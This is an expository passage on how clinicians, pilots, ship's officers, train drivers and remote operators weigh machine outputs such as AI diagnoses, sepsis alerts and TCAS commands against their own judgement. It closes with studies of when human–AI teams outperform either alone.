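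Checking a machine's advice is harder when the machine and the clinician have the same evidence and the machine gives no reasons. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose lung and breast cancer and to estimate bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton is. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements, with no explanation, and this left the radiologists less certain than before.

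Only the lung-cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of comparing each result with their own knowledge and reconciling the two when they differed, which Lebovitz and colleagues call interrogation practices. This took time, and the radiologists were already overstretched. Radiologists in the other two departments regularly ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection. All three groups were humans in the loop with the right to override the AI, but only the lung-cancer radiologists used the arrangement as its designers intended.

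The tools in that study date from before 2020, and many tools now give users more information about what prompted a result. Newer interviews suggest that clinicians still discount advice from older software that remains in use. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians between December 2023 and April 2024, for a median of 21 minutes, about the automatic reading that appears on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not trust the automatic reading, and several said their teachers had told them to ignore it. A few made their own reading first, then compared the two.

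A machine's output is hard to ignore, and even one that a clinician distrusts can shake their confidence in a correct judgement. One junior doctor recalled being "terrified" by an ECG labelled with a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment, though the doctor could find no signs of it in the tracing.

The opposite response was clearest in a laboratory that van Voorst visited in Estonia during several weeks of fieldwork. Staff there used AI to search blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. They told her that they oversaw the AI and that it should never work alone. In practice, they treated its results as facts on which to base a research project or an article. When she asked the head of department whether the AI ever made mistakes, he laughed and said that only humans did.

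Van Voorst argues that nobody was in a position to find out whether the AI was right. No person had ever done the analysis by hand, so the staff had no skill to compare it with, and none of them knew how the software reached its results. She learned that a pharmaceutical company had funded the programmer and asked for software to detect diseases for which the company had, or was developing, treatments. The clinicians seemed to have forgotten this or never known it. Van Voorst could attend only one short meeting about the results, so she may have missed some checking, but the informal conversations she heard followed the same pattern.

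The Dutch dermatologist and the Estonian laboratory staff differ less in character than in what they could check. The dermatologist could examine the mole himself and call the patient in, while the laboratory staff had only the machine's output.

Clinicians' trust in a machine's advice may also depend on how ill the patient is. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, most from intensive-care and emergency departments, at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025. Three-quarters said they would trust AI recommendations for stable patients, but only 44% would for critically ill ones. Clinicians may have good reason to rely more on their own judgement with the sickest patients, because bedside information changes fastest and errors do the most harm in those cases. The survey used hypothetical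 cases, though, and doctors may behave differently under pressure.

### Who acts on a sepsis alert

Hospitals have used sepsis alerts long enough for researchers to study their routine use. Johns Hopkins University developed one such system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). It combines a patient's history, vital signs and test results into a risk score, and its alerts appear in the electronic health record, which both nurses and doctors use. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital in the north-eastern United States between October 2018 and April 2019. TREWS had been running on the wards for six months and in the emergency department for 11.

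In the emergency department, TREWS alerts helped staff decide whom to see next. A nurse said the alerts got patients in front of a doctor a little sooner. The doctors regarded the diagnosis as theirs to make, and several stressed what they learned by being with the patient. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see", said one. Staff described TREWS as a second pair of eyes when they were bombarded with information.

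After early feedback from clinicians, the developers delayed the alert in this hospital's version until there was a sign that an organ was failing, so that anyone who went to the patient would have something to confirm. This shortened the warning time, which is the main reason for predicting sepsis. But a doctor who receives an earlier alert may find a patient who looks well, dismiss the alert and trust the next one less. Clinicians told Henry and colleagues that they might be persuaded to act before symptoms appeared by evidence from a clinical trial, or by the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who then turned out to have sepsis.

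Most of the clinicians did not understand how TREWS calculated its score, and some wrongly believed that it checked each measurement against a fixed threshold. They did not think an explanation would change their decisions. They had learned when to trust TREWS by seeing how it behaved with different kinds of patient and by listening to colleagues. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians, likewise describes how they got to know AI tools by experimenting with them.

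Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of them, over half within an hour. Henry and colleagues report that users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts unless the hospital employs dedicated staff. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed, so a doctor using TREWS expects to dismiss most alerts and has to look at each patient to know which ones. The interviews come from a single hospital that had taken to the system unusually well, and the interviewers' connection to the system's developers may have discouraged criticism. Even so, some clinicians worried that colleagues would let the tool decide and stop assessing patients, and one had already seen this happen.

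When Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced its Sepsis Watch system in the emergency department in November 2018, the alerts went to nurses on the hospital's rapid response team, who were not looking after the patients concerned. A nurse watched the list on a tablet, reviewed the patient's record and telephoned the emergency doctor, who could examine the patient and decide whether to start treatment. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, who studied the project in *Repairing Innovation* (2020), found that much depended on how the nurses handled these calls. The nurses learned to choose when to call and to present the score without seeming to question the doctor's competence. This arrangement spared doctors frequent pop-up messages, but the nurse who first judged the alert had only the patient's record to go on.

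### A machine that reads nurses' worry

In all these cases, a person compares a machine's output with their own impression. The CONCERN system instead produces its output from traces of nurses' impressions.

A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to leave such traces in the record by looking in more often, taking extra measurements and adding comments beside them. Romero-Brufau's study, described in the previous section, found that nurses' worry helps predict which patients will deteriorate, but many hospitals do not collect it. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, other staff rarely read nurses' comments in electronic records. On a paper chart, a nurse could flag a concern by circling a value in red or putting a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records lack an equally visible way to do this.

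CONCERN searches the charting for patterns that indicate a patient is being watched more closely, and combines them into a score that the whole care team can see. The protocol for its trial, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes a year-long study at two sites that randomised groups of patients rather than individuals. The researchers hoped to reduce deaths, cardiac arrests, length of stay, readmissions and unexpected transfers to intensive care.

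Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The trial covered about 60,000 hospital stays on 74 units in two US health systems. Patients on units that used CONCERN had about a 36% lower risk of death than patients on the other units, and their stays were shorter. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, although the protocol had aimed to reduce them. A plausible explanation is that doctors who saw the score moved patients earlier, while intensive care could still help them. The reduction in deaths is very large for a system that only displays information, and it needs to be confirmed in other hospitals.

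The widely used Epic Sepsis Model is meant to warn clinicians of sepsis, but much of its apparent accuracy came from their own suspicion of it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy was 87% when researchers used all the available data, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. It fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. If a doctor orders a blood culture because she suspects sepsis and the score then rises, she may take the rise as independent confirmation, although it largely reflects her own suspicion.

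CONCERN avoids this problem to the extent that it alerts one person to another's worry. A doctor in another part of the hospital does not know that a nurse has taken a patient's blood pressure three times in an hour. The score adds much less for the nurse herself, and she should not treat it as confirmation that she was right to worry. The system also depends on nurses continuing to act on their own unease. If they came to rely on the score and checked on patients less often, the records it is based on would disappear. A ward too busy to chart extra observations could look safe for the same reason.

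### When the surgeon cannot feel the tissue

In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and uses hand controls to move instruments on robotic arms inside the patient. For more than two decades, the most widely used system, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, gave surgeons almost none of the feel they had always used to judge how hard their instruments were pulling or pressing.

Surgeons learned to judge force by eye. They watch a magnified three-dimensional image to see how far the tissue stretches, whether it turns pale as pressure squeezes out the blood, and whether a thread pulls straight.

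Sight is an imperfect substitute for touch because the surgeon sees how far tissue moves, not the force that can damage it. For small movements, force is roughly proportional to stiffness, so if scarred tissue is five times as stiff as healthy tissue, the same two-millimetre stretch takes about five times the force. An experienced surgeon allows for this, but has to guess the stiffness from the tissue's appearance and memories of handling similar tissue. Surgeons who first trained in open surgery have more such memories than trainees who start on a robot. Surgeons also cannot see when an instrument presses on something outside the camera's view.

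The da Vinci 5, a surgical robot that US regulators cleared in 2024, can use instruments with sensors that measure the force at the tip. Motors in the hand controls then push back against the surgeon's fingers. Intuitive, the manufacturer, says surgeons in preclinical tests put up to 43% less force on tissue with these instruments. In 2023, Bergholz and colleagues pooled experiments on touch feedback in robot-assisted surgery and also found that it reduced average and peak forces, mostly in laboratory tasks. These experiments measured force, not how patients recovered, though gentler handling ought to mean fewer injuries.

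The restored touch also differs from the touch of a hand on tissue. A surgeon may come to feel tissue through the controls, as Polanyi's practised user does through a probe. But a sensor and a motor produce the sensation, so it can be wrong in ways that a steel probe cannot. A faulty sensor can make resistance feel low, so surgeons still need their old skill of watching the tissue to check what they feel.

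### Whether patients do better

None of the interviews or observations described here shows that checking, seeking another observation, discounting or deferring improved a patient's health. Interviews, like the neonatal nurses' remembered cases, can leave out hunches that turned out to be wrong. Observation doesn't rely on clinicians' memories, but van Voorst and Lebovitz and colleagues were studying how people worked and did not set out to measure whether the diagnoses were right. The lung-cancer radiologists engaged more with their AI tool than their colleagues did, but this does not show that they missed fewer cancers.

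*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarises an evaluation of TREWS that covered more than 590,000 hospital encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This may reflect the benefit of earlier treatment, but it may also reflect differences between the patients. A doctor can confirm an obvious case quickly, while an unusual illness takes longer to recognise and may be more dangerous for that reason. Researchers can adjust for differences in the record, but the record does not usually include the patient's appearance at the bedside, which probably influenced how quickly the doctor acted.

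A randomised comparison removes much of that doubt. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one centre in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. The trial of CONCERN found fewer deaths.

Both trials compared care with and without the machine's signal, so their results don't show which response to the signal produced the benefit. Staff may have confirmed the danger themselves at the bedside, or simply followed the score. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record what the clinician thought before seeing the output, what the clinician did after seeing it, and the patient's eventual diagnosis.

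## How do pilots, drivers and ship's officers combine instruments with what they see and feel?

A doctor who doubts a sepsis score can examine the patient, but a pilot flying in cloud can't check an instrument by looking outside, and may feel level when the plane isn't. Airlines therefore train pilots to check instruments against each other and with a colleague, and rules written before the flight settle many conflicts between sources. Ship's officers, train drivers and motorists combine their sources differently, and the people who assist driverless cars work from outside the vehicle.

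### Cross-checks and call-outs

An airline pilot's main display shows the aircraft's attitude, meaning the angle of its nose and wings to the horizon, with airspeed, altitude and heading around it. The pilot sets an attitude and a level of thrust, then looks from the attitude display to each of the other readings and back. The readings should agree, so if the attitude display shows level wings while the heading drifts steadily, one of them is probably wrong. Airliners have a display for each pilot and a standby, so the crew can compare three attitude readings and disregard the odd one out.

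With call-outs, one pilot flies while the other monitors and speaks at set points. After take-off, the monitoring pilot says "positive climb" only when the instruments show that the aircraft is rising, and the flying pilot then asks for the wheels to come up. The feeling of climbing is not enough, because acceleration alone can produce it.

Rules also fix when pilots switch from instruments to sight. On a standard instrument approach, the crew can follow a radio beam down through cloud to about 200 feet above the runway. At that height the flying pilot must see the runway or its lights. Otherwise the crew must climb away, even if the pilot thinks the lights are about to appear.

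Pilots must also keep track of which mode the autopilot is in, because the same setting can mean different things in different modes. On early Airbus A320s, the digits 33 could mean a descent of 3,300 feet per minute or a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 140 knots is about 800 feet per minute. A strip at the top of the main display shows the active modes, and many airlines ask pilots to read changes aloud.

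Pilots often miss changes in the autopilot's mode. In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulator flight. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display. They frequently failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Pilots can get some sense of speed and altitude from the outside view or the sound of the air, but they can learn the autopilot's mode only by reading the display.

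### What the controls let a pilot feel

On most Boeing airliners, a motor moves the thrust levers when the automatic system changes engine power, so a pilot with a hand on them feels the change. On Airbus models since the A320, the levers stay in a notch while the computer varies the thrust, so the pilot has to read the engine display or notice the sound. Supporters of moving levers value being able to notice a change without looking, while supporters of fixed levers answer that a moving lever shows only what the system has requested and the engine display shows what the engines are doing.

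The two control columns in a Boeing airliner move together, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. Airbus sidesticks move independently. If both pilots move them at once, the computer adds the two inputs, and a light and a recorded voice warn the crew. Either pilot can press a button to take priority. A few newer aircraft, such as the Gulfstream G500 business jet, have motors that keep the two sidesticks moving together, so each pilot can feel the other's inputs.

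Both designs have carried passengers for decades with very low accident rates, so pilots can evidently fly safely without feeling the other pilot's hand. But because accident rates also depend on the rest of the aircraft, the airline and the training, they cannot show how much the missing cue matters in the rare cases where two pilots disagree.

### How TCAS issues a command

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), whose instructions can take priority over what the pilots see and what the air traffic controller tells them. It sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS uses the distance and closing speed to calculate the time until the two aircraft are closest. Two aircraft ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, or a quarter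 of a nautical mile per second, will be closest in 40 seconds.

At cruising height, the crew first hears "Traffic, traffic" from TCAS about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. According to the flight-training site Angle of Attack, pilots should then look for the other aircraft but not leave their assigned path on this alert alone. About 35 seconds before the closest point, if the aircraft will pass too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend.

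TCAS allows the pilot about five seconds to respond, then a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, which moves the aircraft about 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds. If both crews obey, aircraft that began at the same height pass about 1,500 feet apart. If one crew does the opposite of its command and both aircraft descend at the same rate, they stay at the same height. A command is therefore safe only if the other crew can be expected to obey its own.

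The controller is also working from older position data. TCAS updates the aircraft's relative positions much faster than even the best radar, according to SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* (2023), an article in an online aviation safety library.

### How Überlingen settled the order

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing courses above southern Germany. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the Tupolev's route as Moscow to Barcelona. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

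The Tupolev's crew noticed that TCAS and the controller were contradicting each other. In the timeline from the German accident investigators, the BFU, one crew member says "It says 'climb'", and another answers "He is guiding us down". The controller repeated his instruction, and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended as well. The timeline also shows that the Tupolev's TCAS commanded "increase climb" eight seconds before the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

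The Tupolev's crew under-relied on TCAS when they rejected a command that would have separated the aircraft. But the rules gave them poor guidance. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found the international regulations on responding to TCAS ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

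Specialists knew of the danger before the collision. Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin 1*, described a case in which a controller gave an instruction opposite to a TCAS command, and urged all crews to follow the commands. John Law, who ran the collision-avoidance programme at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was preparing the bulletin when the collision happened. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization rewrote its procedures to make the order of priority clear. Under the European operating rule quoted by SKYbrary, pilots must never respond in the opposite direction to a TCAS command, even if the command conflicts with the controller's instruction to climb or descend.

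The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells pilots in *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* (2008) to follow the collision-avoidance system's command even when what they see contradicts it. A pilot at night can look at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its height, and cannot see which command the other crew has received.

Pilots may refuse a TCAS command that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of high ground ahead take precedence over TCAS. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to a command takes on responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

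TCAS version 7.0, in use at the time, could reverse a command if one crew did not comply, but not while the two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists this flaw as a contributory factor in the Überlingen collision. If the Boeing's command had switched to a climb while the Tupolev was descending, the aircraft might have missed each other. Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic. Because regulators were asking pilots to set aside their own judgement, the flaw mattered more than it would have in a system that only gave advice.

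### Ship sense

Ship's officers have no equivalent of the TCAS rule. Their electronic chart shows the ship's satellite position against charted depths, and their radar shows coastlines and other vessels. The international collision regulations require them to keep a look-out by sight, hearing and all other available means, and warn against assumptions based on scanty radar information, but do not specify which source takes priority. An officer who doubts the position on the chart can take a compass bearing on a lighthouse, or lay the radar image over the chart to see whether the coastlines match.

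Much of a ship's officer's skill lies in a feel for how a particular vessel moves, which seafarers call ship sense. Prison, Dahlman and Lundh interviewed eight master mariners for *Ship sense* (2013). The mariners said they strive for harmony between the ship and its surroundings, using the navigational instruments along with their spatial awareness, their experience and their knowledge of the ship's inertia. In a questionnaire for an earlier paper by Prison on ship sense, mariners rated the ability to sense acceleration and balance almost as highly as vision. Both studies recorded opinions and did not test whether officers with better ship sense handle ships better.

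An officer can learn about a ship's stability from the way it rolls. A common approximation for the time a ship takes to roll from side to side and back, in seconds, is 0.8 times its width in metres, divided by the square root of its metacentric height, also in metres, which indicates how strongly the ship rights itself. A ship 32 metres wide with a metacentric height of 2 metres takes about 18 seconds. If poor loading reduces that height to 0.5 metres, the roll takes about 36 seconds. An officer who knows the ship can feel this slower roll, which neither the radar nor the chart would show.

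Someone new to the sea would probably prefer the slow roll because it feels gentler. A ship's officer has learned to recognise it as a warning, whereas a pilot in a steady turn has no such cue to learn from. In bad weather, officers also use the ship's motion to decide how to meet the waves. In fog, they rely mainly on radar and the electronic chart but still listen for other ships' fog signals. Patraiko (2020), in *Making sense of situational awareness*, advises navigators to use all their senses.

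### Where train drivers look

A train driver often has to act on something that is still out of sight. At 200 kilometres an hour, a train that slows by 0.7 metres per second every second needs about 2.2 kilometres to stop. Drivers therefore learn each route before they drive it alone, including its gradients, signals, stations and the landmarks where they start braking.

Train drivers also judge by feel whether the train is slowing as it should. If wet leaves on the rails halve the braking force, the stopping distance doubles to about 4.4 kilometres. British drivers test the brakes lightly early in a journey, partly to learn how the train responds that day.

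Where signals stand beside the track, train drivers divide their attention between the line ahead and the cab. In *An investigation of train driver visual strategies*, Luke, Brook-Carter and colleagues (2005) describe driving as a primarily visual task that involves watching both. In *The effect of signal infrastructure on train driver visual behaviour*, Luke and colleagues tracked the eyes of 86 drivers on ten routes and analysed 603 approaches to signals. Drivers looked more often and for longer at signals on gantries above the track, so the layout of the railway affects where experienced drivers look.

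In-cab signalling shows train drivers, on a screen, much of the information they would otherwise get from the trackside. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a computer calculates and displays how fast and how far the train may go, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds these limits. *Human factors of train driving with incab control and automation technology*, a University of Nottingham thesis, reports an eye-tracking study of drivers using conventional and in-cab signals on their normal timetabled routes. Drivers with in-cab signalling looked less at the track and more at the speed information in the cab.

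Some of this shift makes sense, because the driver has to look where the instruction appears. But ETCS cannot detect a fallen tree or a person on the line, and a driver who looks inside more is less likely to spot one. An older German protection system, which checks the train at intervals, had a similar effect in a simulator, where twenty experienced drivers drove a 30-minute route with and without it. With the system on, they started to slow later, looked more at the display and cross-checked the track, display and timetable less. Braking later may have been a reasonable use of a backup, but with less cross-checking the drivers would have been less likely to notice a fault in the display.

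### Attention in partly automated cars

A driver feels the road through the steering wheel. In a bend, the wheel's resistance builds as the tyres work harder, then drops as the front tyres approach the limit of their grip, so a wheel that suddenly feels light is a warning. Partial automation keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front while the driver supervises. A motor turns the wheel, so a driver whose hands are on it can feel the system steer, much as a Boeing pilot feels the thrust levers move. However, the motor can mask the feel of the tyres, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel can feel neither the tyres nor the system's steering.

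In 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed 290 occasions when Tesla drivers chose to switch off Autopilot on ordinary highway journeys. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than off. They also looked less often at places that matter for driving, such as the mirrors, and more often down or at the central screen. Of these downward and central glances, 22% lasted more than two seconds, in which time a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 60 metres. Drivers did not compensate with longer glances at the road, which lasted about as long as in manual driving.

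Many cars have checked drivers' attention by sensing the force of their hands on the wheel. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. In around half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. As drivers got used to the warnings, they took their hands off again sooner after each one. Sensing hands on the wheel is therefore a poor way to tell whether a driver is watching the road.

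These results apply to the Tesla software of the time. Tesla has since made much more use of a cabin camera to check where the driver is looking. This is a closer measure of attention, but a camera cannot show whether a driver facing the road has noticed what is there.

### Helping a driverless car from a screen

Companies that run driverless cars employ remote staff to help when a car meets something its software cannot interpret. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how this works. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied that Aurora's staff cannot steer or brake its driverless trucks, but advise them much as a dispatcher advises a human driver.

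Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is roughly one agent for every 43 cars, too many for anyone to supervise continuously. Instead, the car's software sends a question, and an available agent answers it within seconds, then moves on to a question from another car.

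These agents have far less to go on than a driver. Tangermann reports in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that Waymo's agents can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras. According to Motional's letter, its staff can access exterior sensors and cameras but not sound from the cabin. Zoox is an exception because its staff can hear what the car's microphones pick up. None of the seven letters mentions any equipment that conveys motion. An agent who joins when a question arises has also missed the preceding minutes of the journey, which a driver would use to interpret what is ahead.

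The companies deal with this by having the remote agent supply an answer or suggest a path, which the car's software follows only if it decides that doing so is safe. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said in February 2026 that it had never used it outside training.

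The ranking does not prevent every bad answer from having an effect. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so being on the spot did not guarantee the right decision either. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The software could reject a path that its sensors showed to be blocked, but here it had sent the question because it was uncertain what the bus's signals meant,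 so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises concerns about transmission delay. It gives average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered, with 250 milliseconds for Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A car at 35 miles an hour travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal if someone is steering remotely, but much less if the car is stationary and waiting for an answer that takes seconds to give. The frequency of these requests would be a better measure of how far the cars depend on people, but all seven companies refused to disclose it.

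### Rules in transport, discretion in medicine

In transport, it has often been decided in advance which source takes priority. A TCAS instruction takes precedence over the controller's, ETCS can brake a train against the driver's wishes, and a driverless car's software can reject a human adviser's suggestion. The clinicians in the previous section mostly decided for themselves. The Dutch dermatologist chose which scores to investigate, and staff who used the sepsis system TREWS could dismiss its alerts.

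Pilots and doctors also face different problems. Two crews on a collision course have about half a minute and must move in opposite directions, so a shared rule works better than either crew's best guess. Sepsis usually leaves time for a doctor to examine the patient and get information the software lacks. Doctors did not confirm sepsis in most TREWS alerts, and a rule that they must treat every alert would have meant treating all of those patients too.

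Transport leaves some choices to the practitioner, as the collision regulations at sea do, and medicine has a few firm rules of its own about which evidence to trust. An anaesthetist who has mistakenly put a breathing tube into a patient's gullet may still hear what sound like breath sounds, and the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. Guidelines published in 2022 by an international group of airway specialists therefore tell doctors not to rule out a misplaced tube by listening to the chest. If the monitor shows no sustained exhaled carbon dioxide, they must assume that the tube is in the wrong place until they have proved otherwise.

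## When does a person working with a machine do better than either alone?

Pilots must not fly against a TCAS command, while doctors may dismiss a sepsis alert. Which policy gives better results depends on how often the machine is right and how often people are right when they override it. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two alone. Outperforming the person alone is easier, and a hospital that checks only for that may overlook that the machine would have done even better without the doctor.

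### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question and a person then accepts or overrides each answer. The machine is right with probability *a*. The person corrects a share *r* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *d* of its correct answers. Their joint accuracy is:

*a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*

Suppose a machine is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and the person working with it corrects a fraction *r* of its errors but spoils a fraction *d* of its correct answers. The person adds (1 − *a*)*r* to the machine's accuracy and subtracts *ad*, so the person helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ad*.

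Suppose a person corrects half of a machine's errors (*r* = 0.5) and wrongly overrides one in 20 of its correct answers (*d* = 0.05). With a machine that is right 90% of the time, joint accuracy is 0.90 + 0.05 − 0.045 = 0.905, slightly better than the machine alone. With a machine that is right 98% of the time, it is 0.98 + 0.01 − 0.049 = 0.941, worse than the machine alone. In 1,000 cases, the second machine makes 20 errors. The person corrects 10 of them but wrongly overrides 49 of the 980 correct answers.

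The person's judgement is the same in both examples. A more accurate machine leaves the person fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to override by mistake. As machines improve, the person must therefore wrongly override a smaller share of correct answers for the pair to do better than the machine alone.

| Machine's accuracy | Joint accuracy if *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05 | Highest *d* at which the person does no harm, if *r* = 0.5 |
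|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 1.0% |

A likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier for gut feelings, expresses the same condition. The ratio is *r* divided by *d*, or how many times more often the person overrides the machine when it is wrong than when it is right. It has to exceed the odds that the machine is right, which are 9 to 1 for a 90% machine and 49 to 1 for a 98% machine. The person in the example has a ratio of 10. The strongest worry of the nurses in Romero-Brufau's study had a ratio of about 40, still below the 49 needed for a 98% machine. That ratio was for predicting a transfer to intensive care, which may be easier than spotting a machine's mistakes.

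The arithmetic also supports the TCAS rule. Pilots have little chance of recognising the rare command that is wrong, so *r* is close to zero and most overrides would reject correct commands.

The formula treats every error as equally bad, although a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary follow-up appointment. It also treats *r* and *d* as fixed, although people change how they respond to a machine as they get used to it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, and 12% by the second year.

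The radiologists may have learned to stop dismissing correct flags, which would lower *d*, and they may also have stopped catching false ones, which would lower *r*. Agreement rates don't measure who was right, so they can't distinguish between the two. Patient mortality did not change, and each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans per month.

### Measuring overrides in clinical studies

Researchers can calculate *r* and *d* if they record the doctor's first judgement, the machine's output, the final decision and the correct answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calculates both for seven clinical studies in which doctors judged each case alone, saw an AI's answer and then decided. Two of the studies show why correcting many errors is not enough.

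| Task | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Together | Machine's errors corrected (*r*) | Machine's correct answers spoiled (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Diagnosing bowel growths on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% |

The radiologists who read the knee scans corrected a larger share of the machine's errors than the endoscopists did. But they also changed a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, and the machine alone would have been more accurate than the two together. The endoscopists changed far fewer correct answers to wrong ones, so they and the machine did better together than either did alone.

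Campagner and colleagues also proved a general version of this. They assumed that the machine is more accurate than the person, and that the person never changes an answer on which the two agree. Under these assumptions, the pair does better than either alone if, and only if, the person is right more than half the time when overriding the machine.

Doctors working with a machine did better than either alone in three of the seven studies. In all three, the doctors alone were more accurate than the machine alone, while in the other four the machine was more accurate. Seven studies are too few to prove a rule, and five of them used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of real software. But the largest review of such experiments found the same pattern.

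### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, on tasks that ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. To compare different kinds of score, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

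People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54).

One group of researchers in the review ran the same experiment with different material. In classifying bird images, an AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. People with the AI made 17 points fewer errors than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. In detecting fake hotel reviews, another AI was also right 73% of the time. People alone were right only 55% of the time, little better than guessing, and people with the AI reached 69%, four points below the AI alone.

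Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at telling when to trust their own answer. This fits the bird and hotel results, although the review did not test it directly. The overall average hides very large differences between experiments, and the tasks researchers chose may not reflect how people use AI at work.

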